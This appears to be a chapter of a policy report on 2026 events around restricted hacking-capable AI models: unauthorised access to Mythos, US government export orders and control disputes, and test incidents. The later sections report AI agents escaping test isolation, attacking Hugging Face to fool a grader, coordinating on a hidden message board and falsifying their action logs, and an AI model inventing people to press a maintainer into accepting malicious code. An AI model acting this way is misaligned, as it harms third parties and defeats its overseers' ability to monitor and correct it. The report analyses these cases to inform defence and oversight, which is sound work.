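The restriction on Mythos failed on its first day. On 21 April Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people had been using the model since 7 April. They belonged to a private online forum whose members collect information about unreleased AI models. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group part of what it needed to gain access. The group then guessed where to find the model online from what it knew about Anthropic's habits. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of that knowledge came from an earlier breach of Mercor, a start-up that supplies AI training.

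The group used Mythos regularly but reportedly not for hacking, and said it was motivated by curiosity. It gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that vendor.

Most of the detail comes from Bloomberg's documents and an anonymous source, though the live demonstration is good evidence that the access was real. When Bloomberg published its report, Anthropic had still not shut the group out after two weeks of use, perhaps because probes that detect hacking are unlikely to flag ordinary requests.

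Neither the forum's access nor GTG-1002's use of Claude was a takeover of any of the four kinds. But GTG-1002 had to deceive a publicly available model, while the forum gained access to one that Anthropic had decided to withhold from the public.

### Every partner is another way in for a state

David Lindner, head of information security at the software firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the partner companies. He thought a leak was almost inevitable and concluded that China must already have gained access. The incident shows that a few curious people could get in with modest means, and a state has far more resources, but it does not show that China has done so.

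A state could seek access to a restricted model through people and companies outside the laboratory. It could steal the login of an employee at a partner company, or recruit the employee. It could also go through a contractor, a cloud platform that resells the model, or the company that checks users' identities. Or it could have a researcher with genuine credentials apply for access, as it could to obtain the Toronto worm.

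Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 1 percent chance each year of gaining access through any one partner organisation, and that these chances are independent. With 50 partners, its chance of getting in through at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent. With 200, it is 87 percent. If the chance at each partner is only 0.1 percent, the figures fall to 5 and 18 percent. The real chances are not independent, because the same supplier may serve several partners. Stricter requirements for partners can keep the total risk down as the group grows, provided that the partners meet them.

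This kind of access gives a state less than the weights would, because the provider can still close the account. Before then, the state could collect the model's answers to train a copy, as later cases of distillation showed. It may want a partner's list of unpatched flaws more than the model.

### The argument over restriction

Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that all the leading models often refused to help defenders. The AI company Hugging Face tried Anthropic's models in July while responding to a break-in by OpenAI's test agents. The models refused, so the company turned to an open-weight Chinese one. Anyone can run such a model without vetting, including the attackers the restrictions are meant to hold back.

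A week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI argued against limiting access to a small group, writing that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", but by September it was choosing a few testers for Astra.

Supporters of restriction can answer that defenders without access benefit too. When a partner fixes an operating system or a browser, all of its users can install the fix. Mozilla, for example, used Mythos to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. Such fixes help only people who install updates, and they do nothing for software that a company wrote for itself or for an incident already under way.

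Vetting also suits large firms better. Most of the launch partners were among the world's biggest technology companies, with staff who can fill in forms and meet security requirements. A small utility or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may lack the time or money to do this. OpenAI responded by letting individuals verify themselves and offering $1 billion in subsidised access over six months. OpenAI's *Daybreak* lists local governments, community banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers among those who can apply. But wider access also increases the risk from states, which could reach the models through a small organisation with weak security.

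Small projects may need help fixing flaws more than they need money for access, because early access does little for a project that cannot keep up with the repairs. In OpenAI's programme for open-source software, AI-assisted reviews had produced 1,885 findings and 661 repairs, and the projects had accepted 458 of the repairs. Some of the findings are probably false alarms, but finding flaws now seems to be faster than fixing them.

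Outsiders also had to take much of Anthropic's account on trust. Sam Altman, chief executive of its competitor OpenAI, called the promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". InfoQ (2026) described a Reddit discussion that compared Mythos with GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI at first held back over safety fears but that turned out to be harmless. AISI's own evidence weakens this comparison. The law firm Stephenson Harwood notes that AISI has run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos fairly with older models. OpenAI likewise gave AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, access to an earlier hacking model.

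AISI's tests confirm that Mythos was a real advance, but not the claim of thousands of unknown flaws. Outsiders can check that claim only as software makers publish their repairs, and they cannot judge the vetting while both companies keep some users' names secret. The secrecy has some value, since a public list of users would help a foreign intelligence service choose targets.

The head start was short. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale about two weeks after the Mythos announcement, and AISI later found that it finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos. The sale gave the public much of the ability that Anthropic had held back, limited only by OpenAI's safeguards. States that build their own models will soon not need to get past those safeguards. If the assessments that CSIS cites are right, China's hacking models were already level with the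 best American ones or less than a year behind.

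## June to October 2026: the home government as user and controller

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview. In June 2026 the US government overrode the company's choice of users for its two newest models, ordering it to keep them from all foreigners. The same month, the press reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, was using Mythos for offensive hacking. Both events raised the prospect of the US government commandeering Anthropic's models.

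The home government can deal with a laboratory's lawyers or sales team, whereas a foreign spy has to get past the laboratory's defences. The government has four main instruments.

| Instrument | What the government does | What the group can do |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase | Pays for access, and sometimes for staff to adapt the system | Refuse, or write limits into the contract |
| Legal compulsion | Orders the group to hand over, change or withdraw the system | Challenge the order in court, usually while obeying it |
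| Export rules | Requires a licence before foreigners may use the system | Apply, negotiate, or switch the system off |
| Exclusion from contracts | Stops agencies and their suppliers from buying from the group | Sue, or accept the government's terms |

The instruments reinforce one another, because a company that fears exclusion is less free to refuse a purchase. Anthropic could afford to go to court, but most university groups and lone developers of hacking scaffolds could not. None of the disputes below led to an order to hand over model weights.

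### Who sets the limits on military use

Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute before Mythos appeared. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Defense Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

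The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the steps the government took in response. On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk to national security, told all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

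Heise's *Anthropic vs. Pentagon* reports the government's principle, stated by acting attorney general Todd Blanche, that command of military operations belongs to the president and his department and that a technology company has no share in it. Anthropic's lawyer answered at a hearing in May that a government that dislikes a model can choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The two statements are compatible, because a state may choose its suppliers while suppliers set their own terms. The lawsuits are about whether the state may also punish a supplier for those terms.

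The courts have disagreed. Anthropic won a first ruling in California on 26 March, but on 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a separate designation (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026). According to MeriTalk, the appeals judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI during an active conflict, and sided with the military. In late August the California court blocked the blacklist and called the record the government had submitted to justify it "slim". Axios expected the government to appeal, and the Washington case was still open.

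Even a final victory for Anthropic would not force the Pentagon to accept the company's limits, because the department could buy from others. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* notes that after a $200 million contract with Anthropic ended, the Pentagon signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI. One company's refusal constrains a state only while its competitors also refuse or cannot match its model.

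### The NSA's reported use of Mythos

Anthropic's two forbidden uses do not explicitly include hacking. In early June the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the NSA to help it use Mythos for offensive operations. *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026) adds that two people familiar with the arrangement thought the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It is unclear whether the engineers took part in live operations or only set up and customised the model.

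According to TechRepublic, the agency first used Mythos on its own systems, then tested Microsoft's for vulnerabilities, and then began exploring offensive use. Other reports use stronger wording than "exploring". Semafor, for instance, wrote that the agency was reportedly using the model for hacking.

These articles all rely on the Financial Times, so having several of them adds no evidence. WinBuzzer's *The NSA Is Reportedly Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model For Cyberattacks* (2026) notes that neither Anthropic nor the NSA has confirmed the story. The accounts of two unnamed people with knowledge of the arrangement are decent grounds for believing that it existed, but nobody has publicly described a real intrusion that Mythos carried out for the agency.

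If the report is accurate, this was the mildest form of commandeering, since Anthropic agreed to supply the staff. It still fits poorly with Project Glasswing, which Anthropic had presented as a programme for defenders. It also happened while the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, was fighting Anthropic in court. WinBuzzer reports that target approval is still unsettled. This matters because an agent that chose its own targets might count as a fully autonomous weapon, which Anthropic says it will not support.

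### What Mythos found in classified systems

A second claim about the NSA and Mythos is easy to misread as describing an attack on the agency. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told a hearing that the model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours. He attributed this to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force.

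An unnamed official later said this had been a test under Project Glasswing, according to an Associated Press report carried by SecurityWeek. The Next Web (2026) stresses that nobody intruded from outside and that nobody claims the model compromised a real system. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* gives a milder account, in which Mythos quickly found flaws in the systems but did not exploit them. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment.

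The public therefore has a senator's second-hand summary and one anonymous official's correction. The correction is more plausible, because "broke into" is a natural shorthand for a successful penetration test. The model did not escape control in either version. But even the milder version should worry a government, because a rival with a comparable model and a foothold inside a classified network could find the same flaws.

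### The order of 12 June

The day after Warner spoke, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two models it had released three days earlier, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was on general sale, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few Glasswing partners. The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

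The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The government was reacting to a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the government's position as given by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who said that the administration had first tried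 to persuade the company to pause.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws, and that the flaws the company had seen were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports later tests in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. All eight other models that Anthropic tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

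Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial interest in getting Fable 5 back on sale, but the government gave the company no details in writing and published none. If a small, older model could do the same thing, attackers lost nothing when Fable 5 went offline. The government had a better argument in Anthropic's admission that somebody would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak that opened up a wide range of hacking abilities. That would justify close monitoring of Fable 5, but it would apply equally to every company's models.

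### The legal basis

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence, without the usual public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department regularly sends such letters about chip exports to China and does not publish them. According to Mayer Brown, this letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a regulation that lets the department require a licence where an export might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

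Applying export controls to a running model was new. Earlier controls on AI had covered chips and, in a rule that the Trump administration dropped in May 2025, model weights. A customer who uses Fable 5 over the internet never receives its weights. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had told companies that remote use of software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The military intelligence ground was also hard to reconcile with a ban that covered Canadians as well as Russians.

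Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible. He found it strongest for weights, arguable for dangerous outputs such as attack code, and doubtful for a ban on all remote use. An American customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI-driven cloud products, particularly security tools that find vulnerabilities. That would include many sellers of AI penetration testing.

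### How the suspension ended

On 26 June a second letter exempted selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the exemption restored access for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

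Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. It promised to give the government early access to any future model that advances abilities important to national security, and to the model's safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them. It also promised to report serious jailbreaks, share its threat reports before publication, and provide computing power for government research.

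As Anthropic lists them, these promises give officials an earlier chance to object, but not a veto. Bove calls the settlement a "fragile truce" and notes that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, so an open quarrel with Washington would have been costly. The government's influence already extended beyond Anthropic. On the day of the second letter, another developer said it was releasing its new models first to a small group at the government's request, and that it had told the government who was in it.

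Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's technique would score close to zero on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the June dispute, although the companies drafting it all sell models or cloud services and so have a commercial interest in how it scores jailbreaks.

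### The argument for state control

Supporters of state control first point to America's rivals. According to Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*, the NSA was reportedly interested on the grounds that adversaries would certainly be using AI for hacking too. Spy agencies already break into foreign networks, so an agency that gave up the best tool would be weaker without making anybody safer.

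Supporters of government control can also appeal to accountability. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company that can veto military uses makes defence decisions for people who never chose it, without seeing the secret intelligence those decisions depend on. The state is also the only party that can help a laboratory keep out the strongest foreign intelligence services.

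This is a good case for letting a government buy hacking agents and run them itself, but a weaker one for blacklisting a supplier or taking a commercial product away from the public. The accountability argument is weakest when the use is secret, because voters cannot judge an operation they never hear about. If Mythos found flaws across classified networks within hours, it is far from clear that a government would protect a tool others want to steal better than a laboratory does.

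### The argument for legal limits

The June order persuaded several critics that the government needed clearer rules for its own conduct. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process if the government is going to switch frontier models on and off. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls export control the "fastest and least answerable instrument" available. Only ten days before the order, the White House had chosen voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

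Critics also had grounds to suspect that officials were singling out Anthropic. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities, and Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. With public criteria, a court or a competitor could have checked whether the government was treating similar cases the same way.

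*The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) recalls that two days before the order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by a qualified third party. The tests would cover hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei also wanted the government to be able to block models that failed, with protection against political favouritism. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* is more sceptical of any such power. It argues that every model will have weaknesses that need repair, so a government that can shut one down whenever somebody finds a flaw will always have a reason to do so.

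Most of these proposals concern the release of models. A licensing law would have governed the sale of Fable 5, but not whom the NSA may attack with Mythos. The Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" allows any target that existing law does not forbid. The political safeguards that Ee and colleagues proposed in March, such as approval of high-risk operations by a president or minister, come closer to addressing this problem.

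Approval in advance can stay secret, and it adds little delay when an operation takes months to prepare. Both points count against the usual objections that rivals will not bind themselves and that courts are poorly placed to supervise operations, as the appeals judges in Washington suggested.

### Why allies want their own models

Governments and companies in allied countries lost access to Fable 5 when everyone else did. CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic relations, argues that the order angered Europeans and hurt cyber defenders while Chinese competitors gained ground. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might become unavailable overnight.

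In *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), the British academics Woodward and Rogoyski turn this complaint into an argument about security. They reason that frontier models are becoming part of national defence and that a foreign government can now withdraw them within days, while attackers keep nearly the same abilities through open-weight models and false accounts. An ally could therefore lose its best defensive tools while the attacks continued. They compare the situation with GPS, the American satellite navigation system. Washington's ability to deny the signal in a crisis was enough to make Europe build its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

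Few countries could copy that solution for AI. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems. The cost of a leading model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 3.5 each year since 2020 and should pass $1 billion by 2027. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend cheaper kinds of independence.

| What a country controls | Indicative cost | Problem it addresses |
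|---|---|---|
| Its own machines running open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign government cuts off access |
| Open-weight models adapted to its languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Commercial developers neglect small markets |
| Staff who can test, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Officials cannot judge what a model can do |

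A country that follows this plan will always be somewhat behind. By one estimate, better methods halve the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of performance every eight months, so after two years it takes an eighth as much. An older model may be good enough for defensive jobs such as sorting security alerts or reviewing code.

The gap in hacking ability between Chinese and American models depends on the test. The British and American evaluation institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, in July. On the 32-step simulated attack, it averaged 17 steps and finished once in ten attempts, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16, which suggests a lag of about five months. On a harder benchmark of 41 recent browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice, while the best closed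 models did so on about 20.

Governments could also restrict an open-weight fallback. Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July, and Beijing could stop its companies from releasing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep copies of weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them. This would preserve their current capability but would not guarantee access to newer models.

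### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" (NDTV Profit, September 2026).

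These commitments concern how the companies govern themselves. They do not limit what the government may do with a hacking model or set a procedure for orders like the one in June. A company that broke the commitments would risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. The Pentagon dispute had shown that losing those relations can do a company serious harm.

*Dark models* (Lee, 2026) dates Trump's announcement of a new agency called AI Force to mid-September, after industry leaders had called for slower development. Gizmodo (October 2026) reported that on 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a "Super Intelligence Force", apparently the same body under a new name. The choice matters for hacking agents because Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA. To compel a laboratory to do anything, the Force would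 need a new law or an existing power, such as the export rules that Commerce had used in June.

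## July to September 2026: hacking agents leave their test environments

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that AI agents in hacking tests had attacked real computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. These are the clearest cases so far of the fourth kind of takeover, escape from control. They also matter for theft by states, because the tested models had fewer safeguards than the public versions and ran in environments that turned out to be poorly isolated.

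### The attack on Hugging Face

From 7 July OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a very persistent research model that it never planned to release. In each task, an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them off the internet and isolated from one another.

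Some agents found a way to leave notes for others in an internal service that supplied them with software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, which had carried more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Agents also reached the internet through the same service. Between 11 and 13 July, about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of the company's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data.

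Wijk and colleagues found that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the grader worked, so that the agents could fool it. The agents already had the answers, because within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. Some had also read the benchmark's published paper and concluded that the grader would check whether they had used the intended flaw. Many could not use it, because their tasks appear to have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check for the intended flaw, so the break-in could not have improved the agents' scores.

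OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. Employees saw the notes and some forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised them that they did not need to stop it. In early July the agents' activity knocked the software service offline. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, before the leaders handling the incident understood what the message board meant. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, the day agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two incidents the next day.

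Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove confidential information from their report. OpenAI also set the period they could examine, which excluded both the first signs in May and the later intrusion into its own network. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that they left much of the reading to AI agents, including one that had taken part in the attack. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the finding about motive, which depends on how the AI agents interpreted a huge number of messages.

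### Anthropic's and AISI's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, in six of which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. However, a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that supplied the tests, had left the connection open, so the models did not have to defeat any barrier.

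Opus 4.7 attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, but stopped after finding evidence that the target was real. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything. The review relied on an AI search and missed a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. Anthropic (2026) added it in a later assessment.

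AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, and no agent tried to break out of its test machine.

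| Tester | What should have kept agents away from real targets | Why it failed | How the incident came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A sealed environment | Agents exploited unknown flaws in a shared service | Hugging Face announced a break-in, and OpenAI's own alarm came three days later |
| Anthropic | No internet connection | A misunderstanding had left one open | A review of old records, about seven months later in the oldest case |
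| AISI | The agent's understanding of its task | AISI had allowed internet access and had not forbidden such actions | A security alert, three days after the behaviour began |

### Why a state would want the test versions

For these tests, OpenAI and AISI switched off the classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests. Anthropic did the same but kept the models' safety training. OpenAI later found that the software and written instructions used in its public products could make its model's attacks on systems outside the task more than 100 times rarer.

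Those classifiers and instructions are separate from the weights, so a thief who copied the weights of either version would end up with something close to the test version. The safety training would come with the weights, but he could try to train it away. State hackers already seem to care about refusals. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter cites a Bloomberg report that state-sponsored Chinese groups using AI now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. Taiwanese researchers found that these groups mostly use DeepSeek, which is less capable than other models but cheaper and less likely to refuse.

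A tester's login would also be worth stealing. AISI, as a trusted partner, can have the filters switched off on models from competing companies. An account there could be more valuable to a spy than one at an ordinary Glasswing partner, since a single break-in might give access to several laboratories' models.

The poor isolation would also make it easier for a spy to break in. OpenAI's agents moved a key for the internal software service to an outside site, stored stolen credentials in a stranger's account elsewhere, and set up network entry points that may have exposed part of OpenAI's research infrastructure to the internet. Agents built on a second unreleased model later found key material that the first group had left in the internal service and used it to regain administrator access. No public evidence suggests that a foreign hacker found any of this.

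Because the agents tend to trust one another, an outsider could also take control of them. One OpenAI agent hesitated because its target lay outside the task, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. In AISI's tests, an agent left public messages offering to work with other agents, and later agents found and reused accounts and files it had left behind. Anyone who found a place where agents exchanged messages could have posted instructions there, and the agents had no reliable way to tell whether a message came from a fellow agent or an attacker.

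### Seizing control or chasing a test score

The milder interpretation is that the agents were trying too hard to pass a test. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants wishes in unintended ways. Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing its own goal in any of its three cases. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026).

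This reading is plausible because training rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run for its research model, and that the training then reinforced it. When a task was impossible, such a model could only cheat or give up. AISI also found that mistakes in its instructions sometimes made the challenge look unsolvable by permitted means. If this fully explains the problem, solvable tasks, clear limits and rewards for stopping safely should fix most of it.

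On the more alarming reading, a capable agent may seek access, helpers and a way to hide the evidence because they are useful for almost any goal, even if it doesn't want power for its own sake. All three appeared in the Hugging Face attack. Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected credentials and access for the group. Others studied how to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. None of the 1,200 agents alerted a human. Cotra told Axios that even she "was surprised by how obsessively" they reasoned about the grader. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and warns that there might not be another.

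The agents did not act as a disciplined group, however. They got in one another's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. Commentators also disagree about how to describe the agents. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called them a "civilization", and the neuroscientist Anil Seth objected that they "do not experience anything". Whether they have experiences matters for their moral status but does not change the damage to Hugging Face.

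The two readings imply different behaviour by an agent that has a solvable task and knows its target is real, and the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction and the Anthropic model that stopped by itself both favour the milder reading. But AISI's agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports follow-up work that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. AISI repeatedly told Mythos 5 that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. The model often acknowledged the risk of harm and continued, and its reasoning frequently treated real targets as simulated.

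Anthropic then restarted the recorded run from one point. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of the replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The 83 percent is not a general rate of misbehaviour, because the replays began partway through a run that had gone wrong. In AISI's original tests, only about a fifth of Mythos 5's runs contained unsanctioned actions. The difference between the models is more informative, because they all faced the same situation, so the design of the test cannot be the only cause of Mythos 5's behaviour. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

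For now, the milder reading better describes the agents' aims, since nearly all the projects that investigators reconstructed concerned the test, its grader or the access needed to reach them. But whether this was an escape depends on what the agents did and how quickly OpenAI stopped them, not on their aims. By that standard the Hugging Face attack was an escape, because agents acted outside their limits for eleven days before OpenAI began shutting down the runs. It was still far from the lasting independence that forecasters had described in March, because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could switch them off once it decided to.

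### What the new measures would do against a human intruder

| Measure | What the testers did | Effect on a human intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses | OpenAI stopped ExploitGym and held back its largest planned training run, and Anthropic stopped its hacking tests | Little, because the weights already exist |
| Locking up weights | OpenAI moved the research model and its relatives into restricted storage and removed other copies | Fewer places to steal from |
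| Stronger isolation | OpenAI added separate virtual machines and two independent network barriers, and AISI is adding tighter network controls | Harder to spread through the network or carry data out |
| Reading the models' reasoning | OpenAI extended automatic monitors to training and tests of its strongest models | None, unless the intruder works through one of the agents |
| Watching machines and networks | OpenAI is adding sensors and decoys, and AISI is adding live monitoring of its tests | Useful, if staff act on the alarms |
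| Outside evaluators on site | METR and Redwood staff examined transcripts at OpenAI | None, and more people for a state to recruit |

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning training on its latest models intended for release and moved the freed staff to security, safety and alignment. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, Anthropic also temporarily halted training.

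The order to lock up the weights was difficult to carry out. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but six days later it found another version still running. A laboratory can't protect every copy of a model unless it knows where they all are, and a thief could steal the model from a single forgotten copy.

Isolation is probably the best defense against a spy. It is designed for cases where an attacker has already taken over one machine, and it works the same whether the attacker is an agent or a person. It would not stop an employee with legitimate access to the weights.

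Monitoring is less reliable, as the alert of 27 June shows. The alarm led staff to activity that looked like an intrusion, but they traced it to a hacking test and let the test continue. Hacking tests produce much the same traffic as real attacks, so an intelligence service that got into a test environment could hide its activity among them. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule would help against human intruders as well as agents, if staff follow it during important tests.

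OpenAI says its current reasoning monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A human intruder leaves no written reasoning for these monitors to read, but if he captured an agent and used it to do the work, its reasoning might expose him.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped tests or faked results. METR wants independent experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. This would make a company's account of an incident much easier to check, but it conflicts with RAND's advice to reduce the number of people who can reach a model, and a foreign service would like one of its recruits to have the same access. If evaluators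 work on the laboratory's premises, as METR did, the material at least does not have to leave the building.

Cotra calls relying only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because agents with the same motivations will be much more capable in six months. She wants common, enforced standards so that models are no longer motivated to cheat. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unverified sources. Distrusting unverified instructions should also make agents harder for an outsider to take over. Neither kind of training would stop a state that had stolen the weights, because the state could retrain the model to follow its instructions.

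## September 2026: copying a model's abilities through ordinary access

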